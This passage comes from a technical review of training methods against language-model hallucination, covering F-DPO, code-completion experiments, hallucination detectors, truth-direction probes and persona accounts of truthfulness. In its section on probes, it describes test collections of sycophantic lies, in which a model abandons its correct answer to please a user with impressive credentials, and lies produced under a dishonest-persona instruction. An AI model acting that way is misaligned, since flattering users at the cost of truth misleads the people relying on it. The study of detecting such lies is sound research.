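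Training on pairs of long answers improved recall much less. When Zhang and colleagues reran FactTune, accuracy on short questions stayed at 56.2% for Qwen2 and rose only from 48.2% to 50.4% for Baichuan1. They were comparing it with their own method, but the result agrees with the losses on short questions that Yuan and colleagues reported.

### Tests from 2026

F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, starts from pairs that reflect people's general preferences, where the preferred answer may be the false one. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. The loss is

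−log σ(β × (m − λΔ))

where m is the log of the factor by which the ratio of preferred to rejected probability has grown since training began. Δ is 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is not, and 0 otherwise. With Δ at 0, this is ordinary DPO.

The main experiments used a very large λ of 100. In the Canberra example with β = 1, DPO's push drops to one sixth once the ratio has grown fivefold. Under F-DPO, the push would stay at almost full strength until the ratio had grown by a factor of nearly e¹⁰⁰. The paper reports that helpfulness held up or improved on most of the seven models it tested, although such a persistent push might be expected to damage the model's writing.

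On held-out prompts from the same collection, the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged these answers, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini accepts. TruthfulQA is an outside check, but the paper reports it for only one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Its MC1 score rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO. With 500 questions, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

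The scoring raises doubts because MC1 and MC3 are identical for all seven versions of the model in the comparison, although they measure different things and differ in every TruthfulQA result given earlier. When the model wrote its own answers, their word overlap with the true reference answers fell slightly. Overlap is a poor measure of truth, but the drop means that the evidence of transfer comes only from tests where the model chose among ready-made answers.

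Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested transfer from short statements to biographies in a different way. They measured how much more probable a claim is under a model when the prompt introduces it as factual than when the prompt introduces it as false. This difference separates true from false claims fairly well in English but poorly in Hindi, so they trained Qwen-3.5-4B to give each Hindi statement the same difference as its English translation, without using labels for which statements were true.

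On 50 Hindi biographies, precision rose from 27.5% to 32.9%, and the number of correct claims per biography rose from 3.2 to 3.6, so saying less can't explain the whole gain. A version that matched the full probabilities instead of the difference reached almost the same precision, but its correct claims fell to 2.7. The effect and the sample are both small, and Srey and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. In English biographies, the same model gained one percentage point of precision and lost a few correct claims.

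Attempts to repeat published gains have not always succeeded. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran FactGRPO, an online method with the same form of reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used. After 400 training steps, precision had risen by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of general factual requests, about a tenth of the published gains. The answers had also become less detailed. The run had a smaller budget than the original, which may explain much of the shortfall.

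It also showed that a trained habit can be largely limited to the kind of prompt used in training. The reward requires a fixed answer format, which the model used in 83% of its biographies, but in only 6% of its answers to the short questions of SimpleQA and less than 1% of its answers on TruthfulQA.

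## Does it carry over to new kinds of error?

A developer can't list every way a model may go wrong. Pairs made by swapping names and dates contain no exaggerations, faulty reasoning or invented causes, so training on them may do nothing to prevent those errors. Guo raised the same worry about the fabricators used in contrastive decoding.

Most of the direct evidence comes from detectors, which label a text as true or false, and from models that complete code. Good results on these tasks don't show that a model will make fewer errors in its own prose, just as GPT-3's skill at judging answers to TruthfulQA didn't show that it could write true ones. Some of these studies also used ordinary likelihood training instead of a contrastive loss.

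### What a clean test would look like

Suppose a developer has three sets of false summaries of articles like the one about the Leeds factory. One set contains wrong numbers, another wrong places, and the third invented causes, such as a rejected pay freeze. To test whether training on the first two sets transfers to invented causes, the developer leaves the third set out of training and compares three models. The percentages here are made up.

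| Training | Summaries with an invented cause |
|---|---|
| True summaries only | 20% |
| True summaries, plus wrong numbers and places | 16% |
| True summaries, plus all three kinds of error | 10% |

Training on all three kinds of error lowers the rate of invented causes by ten points, and training on only numbers and places lowers it by four, so 40% of the benefit carries over. The articles, the number of pairs and the model that writes the errors have to be the same in both runs, or they could explain the difference. The developer would then repeat the test, leaving out each of the other kinds in turn, because some kinds may be more alike than others. The same test works for a detector, scored by the share of invented causes it recognizes.

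TrueBrief's comparison of swapped names with rewritten sentences came fairly close to this, but the differences were about as large as the random variation.

### Training on one kind of error in code

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) studies code autocomplete, where a model fills a gap between two pieces of code and sometimes calls functions that don't exist. The researchers collected about 400,000 gaps from public code, each with the line the developer had written. Three OpenAI models then wrote false completions of four kinds: an invented method (a named operation), a fake parameter (an input to a method), an undefined variable, and an invented import (a line that loads outside code).

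Their main method was likelihood training on the correct completions only. They tested it on Delulu, a set of 1,950 gaps built around the same four kinds of error. The score is the percentage of completions that match the developer's code exactly, apart from spacing. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Training | Exact match on Delulu, % |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9 |
| Methods only | 57.3 |
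| Parameters only | 57.0 |
| Undefined variables only | 57.1 |
| Imports only | 25.5 |
| All four kinds, about three times as many examples | 61.7 |

About six points of the full method's gain came from learning where to stop, since the untrained model scored 48.8 when the researchers cut its completions to the right number of lines.

Erfanian and colleagues conclude that methods, parameters and variables are interchangeable because training on any one of them teaches the model not to invent names. But the model never saw the invented names. The OpenAI models wrote errors of every kind for the same gaps, so the "methods only" and "variables only" sets both contain correct code from the same pool. The scores would probably be similar even if learning to avoid one kind of error didn't help the model avoid the others. The import set differs because its gaps are import lines. A model trained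 on those lines alone tended to write short, import-like text everywhere, which explains why it did worse than the untrained model.

The researchers also trained on both the correct and false completions in each pair, using all four kinds of error. They used ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which combines the likelihood loss with a term that favours the correct completion over the false one. This scored 62.4, only 0.7 points more than training on the correct completions alone. The gain for a 3-billion-parameter model was also small, at 1.0 points.

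DPO scored 24.2, far below the untrained model. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to the model writing past the end of the gap, but cutting its completions to the right number of lines raised the score only to 25.8. DPO may also have lowered the probability of the correct completions, which ORPO's likelihood term guards against.

A developer could test this properly with the same data by training a model with ORPO on invented methods alone and counting how often it then invents variables.

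### From one collection of errors to another

*Teaching with Lies* (Pandit, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train hallucination detectors on pairs from HaluEval and MedHallu, with the true answer preferred and the false one rejected. The trained models then labelled answers as hallucinated or not. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B in per cent.

| Training pairs | MedHallu | HaluEval |
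|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 73.2 |
| MedHallu only | 78.4 | 59.3 |
| HaluEval only | 64.4 | 79.3 |
| Both | 78.2 | 76.7 |

Training on MedHallu alone made the model 14 points worse on HaluEval. Training on HaluEval alone improved accuracy on MedHallu by 8 points, about a third of the gain from MedHallu's own pairs. The two collections differ in topic, style and the model that wrote the errors, and any of these differences could be responsible. The "MedHallu only" row may contain a copying error, because its MedHallu scores are identical to those the paper gives for a model trained on a different selection of pairs.

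Pandit and colleagues also ran a test on topics closer to the training data. They applied the detector trained on both collections to three parts of HaluBench that it had not trained on. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 57.3% on DROP, a set of reading comprehension questions, and from 56.1% to 62.5% on questions about Covid-19. It rose only from 55.2% to 57.7% on PubMedQA, which has questions about medical research.

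The detector gained 21.6 points on MedHallu, which pairs medical questions from PubMedQA with false answers, but only 2.5 points on similar questions with false answers made in another way. Much of what it learned may be specific to how MedHallu's errors were written. The two tests could also differ in other ways, such as the length of the answers, so the gap is only weak evidence about how well training carries over to new kinds of error.

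### Easy errors first

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether the order of the pairs matters, using curriculum learning, in which training moves from easy examples to hard ones. They used MiniCheck to estimate how well the context supported each false answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Low-scoring answers are easier to recognize as false. They discarded answers below 0.25 and sorted the rest from easiest to hardest. The comparison models received randomly chosen false answers. The table shows F1 scores for detecting hallucinated answers.

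| Parameters | MedHallu, random | MedHallu, graded | HaluEval, random | HaluEval, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.528 | 0.664 | 0.446 | 0.611 |
| 3 billion | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.631 | 0.753 |

The gain for the smaller model means little. About half of the MedHallu answers are false, so a detector that labels every answer as hallucinated would get an F1 of about 0.66. The smaller model's accuracy was only 52.7% on MedHallu, and its 46.8% on HaluEval was slightly worse than guessing. Graded training may simply have made it answer "hallucinated" more often.

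The larger model's results are more convincing because its accuracy was well above chance on both tests. When the researchers kept the easiest answers and only sorted them, the model still scored 0.743 and 0.744, so discarding easy answers explains little of the advantage. But random training had lowered this model's HaluEval score from 0.726 to 0.631, which means much of grading's benefit on that test came from avoiding this drop.

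Erfanian and colleagues instead measured difficulty by how many of three language-model judges accepted the false code for a gap. They sorted the gaps into easy, medium and hard groups, then trained on the correct completions for 5,000 gaps from each group. Exact match on Delulu was 32.7 for the easy group, 37.4 for the medium group and 37.7 for the hard group.

This is weak evidence for choosing hard examples. All three models did worse than the untrained one, which scored 42.9. In another experiment, 5,000 gaps sampled without regard to difficulty gave a score of 18.7, although one would expect a mixed sample to fall between the easy and hard groups. Scores at this size evidently vary by much more than the five points separating the groups.

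Neither study held out a kind of error from training. A model that learns to recognize subtler wrong dates may be no better at recognizing invented causes, so a benefit from grading would not by itself show that the training carries over to new kinds of error.

### The same errors from another model

In the experiments so far, the kind of error and its author often changed together. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) changed only the author. Qwen3-32B rewrote sentences in human-written peer reviews of conference submissions to insert errors of nine broad kinds, including wrong numbers, exaggerations and faulty reasoning. These divide into 205 narrower kinds, such as a citation with the wrong year.

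The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B to classify whether a review contained a hallucination. They used ordinary likelihood training on the correct verdicts, so the method is not contrastive, although the training data included both true and false reviews. For two conferences, they compared its F1 scores on errors from three models.

| Model that inserted the errors | NeurIPS reviews | ICLR reviews |
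|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as in training | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7 | 89.2 |

The scores fell by at most two points, and rose slightly with Llama. Lin, Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector recognizes false content rather than one model's habits. The result does make it unlikely that the detector relies on habits peculiar to Qwen. But people wrote the original reviews, and all three models inserted machine-written sentences, so a detector could succeed partly by noticing the change from human to machine writing. The kinds of error also stayed the same throughout.

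Transfer from other checking tasks was much worse. Four fact-checking systems developed for other kinds of text were right about 51–52% of the time on whole NeurIPS reviews, where guessing would give 50%. Unfamiliar kinds of error are only one possible reason for the low accuracy, because checking a review also requires finding evidence in a long technical paper.

### Errors that nobody planted

When the errors are reviewers' own, a detector can't find them by telling machine writing from human writing. Two experts checked 1,161 unaltered NeurIPS reviews against the papers under review and found hallucinations in 20. Lin, Yao and colleagues then ran several detectors on the same reviews, including their own, which they had trained only on ICLR reviews with planted errors.

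| Detector | Found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 95% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 16 | 264 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 15% |

The trained Qwen3-32B found every hallucination but also flagged 252 of the 1,141 clean reviews, a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Clean reviews outnumber those with hallucinations by 57 to 1, so even this moderate rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. An editor who checked all 272 flagged reviews would find a real hallucination in about one in 14.

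Lin, Yao and colleagues suggest using the detector as a first filter, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. That would cut the number of reviews to check by about three-quarters. Claude, which had no special training for the task, missed three hallucinations but raised only three false alarms.

Training on planted errors helped with natural ones. It cut Qwen3-32B's false alarms by a quarter and added one correct detection. For the smaller model, it cut false alarms by almost a third and added two correct detections. However, the larger model's success in finding errors mostly predated training. The sample is also small. A detector that finds 86% of hallucinations in the long run would find all of a random 20 about 5% of the time.

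It is harder to say whether any of the natural errors were of a new kind, because the 205 kinds in the training data were meant to be comprehensive and probably included many of the reviewers' mistakes. In a separate check, two experts examined 200 alarms that a detector trained on those kinds had raised in a larger collection of reviews, and confirmed 11 hallucinations. One reviewer had written that a paper used the language model phi-3, when it used Phi-2. Another said that a method minimizes a value that it maximizes. All 11 fitted the training kinds, but the detector might have missed errors of other kinds.

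Some false alarms occurred when reviewers repeated exaggerated claims from the papers they were reviewing. The detector had learned to recognize exaggeration, but recognizing a familiar kind of error is not enough if the detector can't tell whether the reviewer invented the claim or repeated it from the paper.

### Real code changes

The code models appear to fail much more badly on natural material. After training on correct completions, Erfanian and colleagues' 3- and 7-billion-parameter models scored 58.7 and 61.7 on Delulu, but only 3.6 and 4.2 on Real-FIM-Eval, a collection of 17,879 additions that developers made to real programs.

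The researchers offer two reasons for the low scores. Many of the additions are longer than the single names and arguments that the training targeted, and a model has to reproduce the developer's exact names even where other code would work equally well. They also note that the untrained models scored only 0.2, so the improvement is large relative to the starting point.

Most of the gap existed before training, so it does not measure failed transfer. The untrained models already scored 45.9 and 42.9 on Delulu and almost nothing on the real additions. The researchers included Real-FIM-Eval to check general coding ability, on material they say is unrelated to hallucinations. A completion can fail this test without inventing anything, for example by calling a variable "total" where the developer wrote "sum". Measuring transfer to natural hallucinations would require counting the invented names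 in the models' completions.

Pandit and colleagues also trained a detector with natural errors as negatives. These were wrong answers that a language model had given to ordinary questions. The resulting 3-billion-parameter detector was 71.7% accurate on MedHallu, compared with 78.2% for the one trained on errors written on request. They conclude that carefully written errors make better negatives. But MedHallu's false answers were also written on request, so the test favoured the detector trained on such answers. A fair comparison would test both detectors on natural errors too.

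### Detail errors and similar vectors

Theory also gives a reason to expect contrastive training to miss some kinds of error. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) considers sentence encoders, which turn text into vectors. Developers commonly train these encoders with representation contrast.

A wrong answer about how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works might describe the repair of misfolded proteins. This brings in vocabulary from another subject, which moves the answer's vector away from those of correct answers. A wrong answer about an American retirement account might instead invent a flat 15% tax on withdrawals. This answer uses the same financial vocabulary as a correct one, so its vector should stay close. Similarly, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both plausible answers to a question about Australia's capital, and an encoder trained on similarity is unlikely to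 separate them.

Marín therefore predicts that the direction from a question's vector to an answer's vector can reveal when an answer strays from the expected subject, but not when it gets a detail wrong within that subject. He calls the second part a working hypothesis because he has no proof that it holds for every encoder trained this way. He also had one person write 212 wrong answers from memory, to avoid the traces that models leave when prompted to write false text. He matched the lengths of these answers to those of the correct ones, which removes an obvious cue, but one person's mistakes may not be typical.

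His test on HaluEval lacks that protection. He measured whether an answer's vector was closer to the question than to the source text, a pattern he expects in answers that ignore the source. This measure separated true from false answers with an average AUROC of 0.805 across five encoders. Answer length alone does better on this dataset, where false answers tend to be longer. These longer answers may also resemble the question because they repeat its words, so the result could reflect their form as much as their content.

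The prediction about details depends on what the encoder learned to separate. Ordinary sentence encoders learn from pairs of related and unrelated texts, without truth labels. But when the negatives are false statements, as in the Canberra example, the loss separates even sentences with nearly the same wording. Marín's argument therefore doesn't rule out representation contrast with truth labels.

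Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, built a detector of this sort, called CPIL. Each input combines a document with a claim about it. A positive pair is the same input in two wordings, made by translating it into French, Spanish or Chinese and back. A negative pair has the same document but two different claims, one supported and one not. For the Leeds article, the claims might be that the factory will cut 200 jobs and that it will cut 2,000. The loss is

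max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 1.5)

where d⁺ is the distance between the vectors of the positive pair and d⁻ is the distance for the negative pair. (The paper defines d as cosine similarity, but training would then push paraphrases apart, so it presumably means a distance.) If the paraphrases are 0.1 apart and the two claims about jobs 0.2 apart, the loss is 1.4, and training moves the paraphrases closer together and the two claims further apart. A second stage trains a small classifier on the vectors, using ordinary labels.

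CPIL reached an average F1 of 79.1 on 11 collections of claims and documents, using about 1% of the available labelled examples. A version without the contrastive stage scored 76.8 using nearly all of them. Most of this difference comes from one collection, summaries of CNN articles, where the scores were 92.0 and 70.9. Without that collection, the averages are 77.9 and 77.4. The clearest benefit of the contrastive stage is that it needs far fewer labels to reach similar accuracy.

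Even the average depends on small choices. When the researchers made all the paraphrases by way of Spanish, it fell to 72.0, compared with 77.4 by way of Chinese. On RAGTruth, a collection of errors that models made without being asked to, the contrastive stage raised F1 from 83.6 to 84.7, which suggests at most a slight benefit for such errors.

Lin, Hong and colleagues did not hold out any kind of error from training, so Marín's argument may still apply. If the labelled pairs contained only wrong numbers, training would directly push the model to separate "200 jobs" from "2,000 jobs", but not "because of falling sales" from "because of rising costs". Those last two claims might keep similar vectors, and the detector would then miss the false one. The detector might instead learn to compare any claim with its document, and then it would recognize the invented cause as well.

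## Does the model learn truth or something that goes with it?

A model that picks the true text in every training pair may have learned to recognise truth, or only a feature that the true texts happened to share. Given "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia", it could succeed by favouring names that often appear together. It would then fail on "Paris is not in Australia", which is true even though the two names rarely appear together. Tests that resemble the training pairs can't show which one the model learned. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for a representation of truth and asked how pretraining could produce one.

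### Reading truth from activations

Their main tool is the probe, which Newman and colleagues used to filter training texts. To train one, researchers run a language model on statements labelled true or false and record the vector h that one layer computes, often at the last token. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average vector μ and fit

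p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

where σ is the function from the DPO loss that turns a number into a probability. The fitting adjusts only w, which researchers call a truth direction, and leaves the language model's weights alone.

Researchers score a probe by AUROC, and this time the true statements should score higher. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 still means the probe does no better than guessing, but a value near 0 means it separates the two groups almost perfectly with the labels reversed, so reversing its scores would bring the AUROC close to 1.

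If a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about chemistry, the model probably represents truth similarly in both subjects. This is only indirect evidence about contrastive training. Contrastive losses don't specifically push the weights towards a truth direction, so if text length separates the factual and hallucinated examples more easily, training can use length even when a good truth direction exists. A model may also contain information that it doesn't use when it generates text.

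### One direction or many

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues argued in a June 2025 workshop paper, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, that each kind of task has its own truth direction. They had models of up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven collections, labelled each answer right or wrong, and trained a probe on each collection. Probes trained on any of three general-knowledge collections also worked on the other two, but probes for biology and mathematics did not transfer well. A probe trained on six collections did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself.

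Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues describe as nearly orthogonal (close to a right angle). That description is loose, because two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions have a similarity very close to 0. A value of 0.4 would suggest that the probes share a good deal.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found much better transfer. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction (such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethics. They also built two collections of lies. For sycophantic lies, the model first answered a science question, then changed its answer when a user with impressive credentials preferred another. For "expectation-inverted" lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true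 statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Facts about the world | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of statement | Either kind of lie | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitions | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of statement | about 0.28 |

The 0.28 probably comes from the labels, though it looks like the worst failure in the table. In the expectation-inverted collection, true statements are labeled "lie", so a probe that partly detects literal truth will get ordinary statements backwards. Reversing its predictions would give 0.72. The 0.55 is more worrying because the probes trained on ordinary statements barely detected when the model abandoned its own answer to please a user.

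A probe trained on all the domains scored highly on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that training on a single domain often fails to find it.

However, the joint probe had seen examples from every domain, and separate directions could produce the same result. Suppose truth lies along one axis for geography and a perpendicular axis for arithmetic. A probe that adds the two readings can work on both subjects even though the model has no common representation of truth, but it would fail on law if truth there lay along a third axis. Azizian and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since their probe trained on all seven collections did about as well as the plain sum of the seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues also acknowledge that their general directions may be mixtures of specific ones.

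Their evidence for narrow directions is firmer. They repeatedly trained a probe on all domains and removed its direction from the activations, until little general information remained. Probes trained on what was left were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

Ying and colleagues also object to comparing probes by ordinary cosine similarity. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine similarity of −0.98, so they look like opposites. But the second coordinate varies so little that the probes rank statements almost identically. Weighting each coordinate by its variance gives a similarity of 0.98. Similarity weighted in this way explained 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The objection weakens Azizian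 and colleagues' geometric argument, but it does not account for the failed transfer.

The disagreement may come partly from the statements each study used. Ying and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write most of theirs, and asked for basic, widely known facts. A large model can surely classify "Berlin is the capital of France" as false. Azizian and colleagues used the tested model's own mistakes, some of which it may have been unable to detect. Their setting is closer to hallucination, so their less encouraging result probably deserves more weight here.

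Further training can also shift truth directions. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Contrastive training might shift the directions too. If so, how well a probe transfers before that training would be a poor guide to what the trained model does.

### Negation and other reversals

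Poulis and colleagues examined all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. Tested on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10. It classified nearly every true negated sentence as false and nearly every false one as true. In the middle layers, the probe worked on both affirmative and negated sentences.

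A probe that measures how strongly a city and a country are associated would behave this way, because adding "not" changes whether the sentence is true but leaves the association intact. Poulis and colleagues' measurements support a similar explanation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction unaffected by negation explained about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the unaffected direction was dominant. A developer who applies representation contrast to an early layer may therefore train the model on association rather than truth.

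Wording alone can produce such a reversal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words of statements, with no access to a language model. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, it was wrong every time on statements that one number is smaller. It had presumably learned that a high number comes first in a true sentence. On the same test, a published probe on Llama-2-13B was 7% accurate, hardly better than the word-only classifier, and one on Llama-2-70B was 55% accurate.

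But probes usually detect more than wording, which was close to useless on most of the collections in that comparison. A word classifier trained on plain and negated sentences about cities was 50% accurate on negated Spanish translations, while the published probes reached 96% and 99%.

Probes do worse when the model has to work out an answer. One of Poulis and colleagues' tasks used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on the same task with two names scored 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on the five-name version scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the drop. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt changed the truth direction for simple facts, so that it was almost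 at right angles to the one found without the question.

### Steering with a truth direction

Researchers can test whether a model uses a truth direction by adding a multiple of it to the activations and checking whether the answers change. Ying and colleagues did this with Llama-8B on 1,024 short factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much the log of the ratio of their probabilities changed.

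Steering along the domain-specific directions raised the log of the ratio between the right and wrong answers' probabilities by 0.05 on average, which makes the right answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, since steering along the sycophancy direction alone did even more harm. All these effects are small, and the helpful ones were largest where the model already favoured the right answer. The general direction may therefore be useful for monitoring a model but poor for correcting it.

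Shaolei Zhang, Tian Yu and Yang Feng introduced TruthX in 2024. It contrasts the representations of true and false texts to learn a space that separates them. *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) describes how TruthX then edits the model's activations in this "truthful space" while the model answers. Like contrastive decoding, TruthX leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The developer has to choose how many layers to edit and how strongly. For the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) edited 10 layers of Llama-2-7B at a strength of 4.5, the values that TruthX's developers had found best. Because those values suit one benchmark, a high score on it is weak evidence that the edit works on other subjects. *TruthFlow* (2025) computes a separate correction for each question and claims strong transfer to unseen domains.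 That would fit Ying and colleagues' finding that specific directions steer better than a general one.

### Truth as the mark of a reliable author

Pretraining texts carry no truth labels, so it isn't obvious why a model would represent truth. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that it learns about authors. Authors who are reliable on many subjects share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call such a group a persona. A model can predict text better if it infers which kind of author wrote it. On this account, training on true answers teaches the model to write like a reliable author, and this should carry over to subjects that the training never mentioned.

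They tested this by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on 80% of TruthfulQA's questions, with one version trained on true answers and another on false ones. The training was not contrastive, because each version learned to imitate single answers. They tested the models on the remaining questions and on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

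| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA answers | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |

Practice at answering questions can't explain the gain in truthfulness, because training on the same number of TriviaQA questions made the model less truthful. The model also didn't need to train on the topics it was tested on. When Joshi and colleagues left out a group of categories, such as health, law and other specialised fields, truthfulness on those categories still rose to nearly the same level. Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four-fifths, which suggests that the training brought out an ability the model already had.

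The last column gives reason for caution, though. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model could learn to contradict the question. On the second benchmark, which they added to rule out such tricks, training on true answers raised the score by only five points, with a margin of error of about ten on each figure. Training on false answers lowered the score by much more, so the effect of training did carry over, but more clearly towards falsehood than towards truth.

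Joshi and colleagues also limit their account to falsehoods that people write, and exclude facts that a model makes up. An unreliable author may claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but authors of every kind can correctly name Westlife's first album. Writing like a reliable author would therefore help a model less with facts like the album's title.

For a controlled test, they trained a small model from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful author would write 5 as the answer to "3 op 2" and an untruthful author would write 1. In the first corpus, authors A and B used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and author C used it at most 20% of the time. In the second corpus, each of the three was truthful about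 only two of the four operators, and there was little overlap in which operators they were truthful about.

Another author, G, was truthful but appeared with only three of the four operators. The model trained on the first corpus favoured the true answers when asked for G's answers with the fourth operator. The model trained on the second corpus favoured the false ones, because the author most similar to G was wrong about that operator. Both corpora contained true answers for every operator, but G's truthfulness carried over to the fourth only when some authors in the corpus were consistently truthful.

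Probes recovered both the true and the false answer from the model's activations with 79% to 100% accuracy, regardless of the kind of author named in the equation. Fine-tuning may therefore only need to change which stored answer the model outputs. This fits the results on short questions, where preference training improved recall of well-known facts without adding new ones.

If a persona depends on style, a false text in an encyclopedic tone could pass as true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that style isn't necessary. Their artificial texts each contain two facts, which are either both true or both random. A model that notices a false first fact knows not to expect the true second one. With perfect knowledge of which case it is in, it saves

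H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on predicting the second fact, where ρ is the share of true texts. The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Yet even at 99%, a small model came to separate true from false texts. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and the separation appeared after about 7,500.

In these texts, a fact counts as "true" if it is the one that usually appears with its subject, so the mechanism would treat a misconception as true if most authors shared it.

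Real models do respond to earlier falsehoods. The probability that Llama-3-8B gave to the correct ending of a factual statement fell by a factor of about 4.5 when the sentences before it were false instead of true. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled certainly false occurred together in news articles about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this sort usually mark events that the article says did not happen, so an accurate report that a strike was called off would count as containing a falsehood.

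### Random and systematic falsehood

A model might favour truth even without reliable authors to learn from, because true answers, unlike errors, are consistent with one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

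He measured preference by the share of probability on the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P over all possible errors)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%. In the more common test, a model passes if it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular error. This overstates the model's accuracy when errors take many forms. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.3 and ten wrong cities 0.07 each, it passes all ten comparisons but is wrong 70% of the time.

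| Parameters | Random errors, share, % | Random errors, single comparisons won, % | One false rule, share, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

When the errors were random, the largest model put 59.0% of the probability on correct solutions, a real but modest preference. The smaller models showed no preference, although part of their shortfall comes from spreading probability over errors that never occurred in training. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solutions. The values just below 50% occur because the false solutions are shorter.

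In a further experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the wrong answers came from a table that the models could learn to use by looking at one digit of the problem. The correct share fell to 43% to 45%, from 54% to 57% with random errors. The models still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the specific error from the table, so they may have become less sure of the truth without coming to favor the false system.

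Krestnikov is the paper's only author, and its models are far smaller than current chatbots. The models did favor the truth over one false rule of a different design, with a correct share of 55.6%, and he has no explanation for this result. He also withdraws several claims from the paper's first version, including one that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress. The remaining claims fit the superstition about broken mirrors, which writers repeat in the same form each time. Training by imitation seems to do little against errors of this kind, so negative examples could help most with them.

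### What is true and what sounds true

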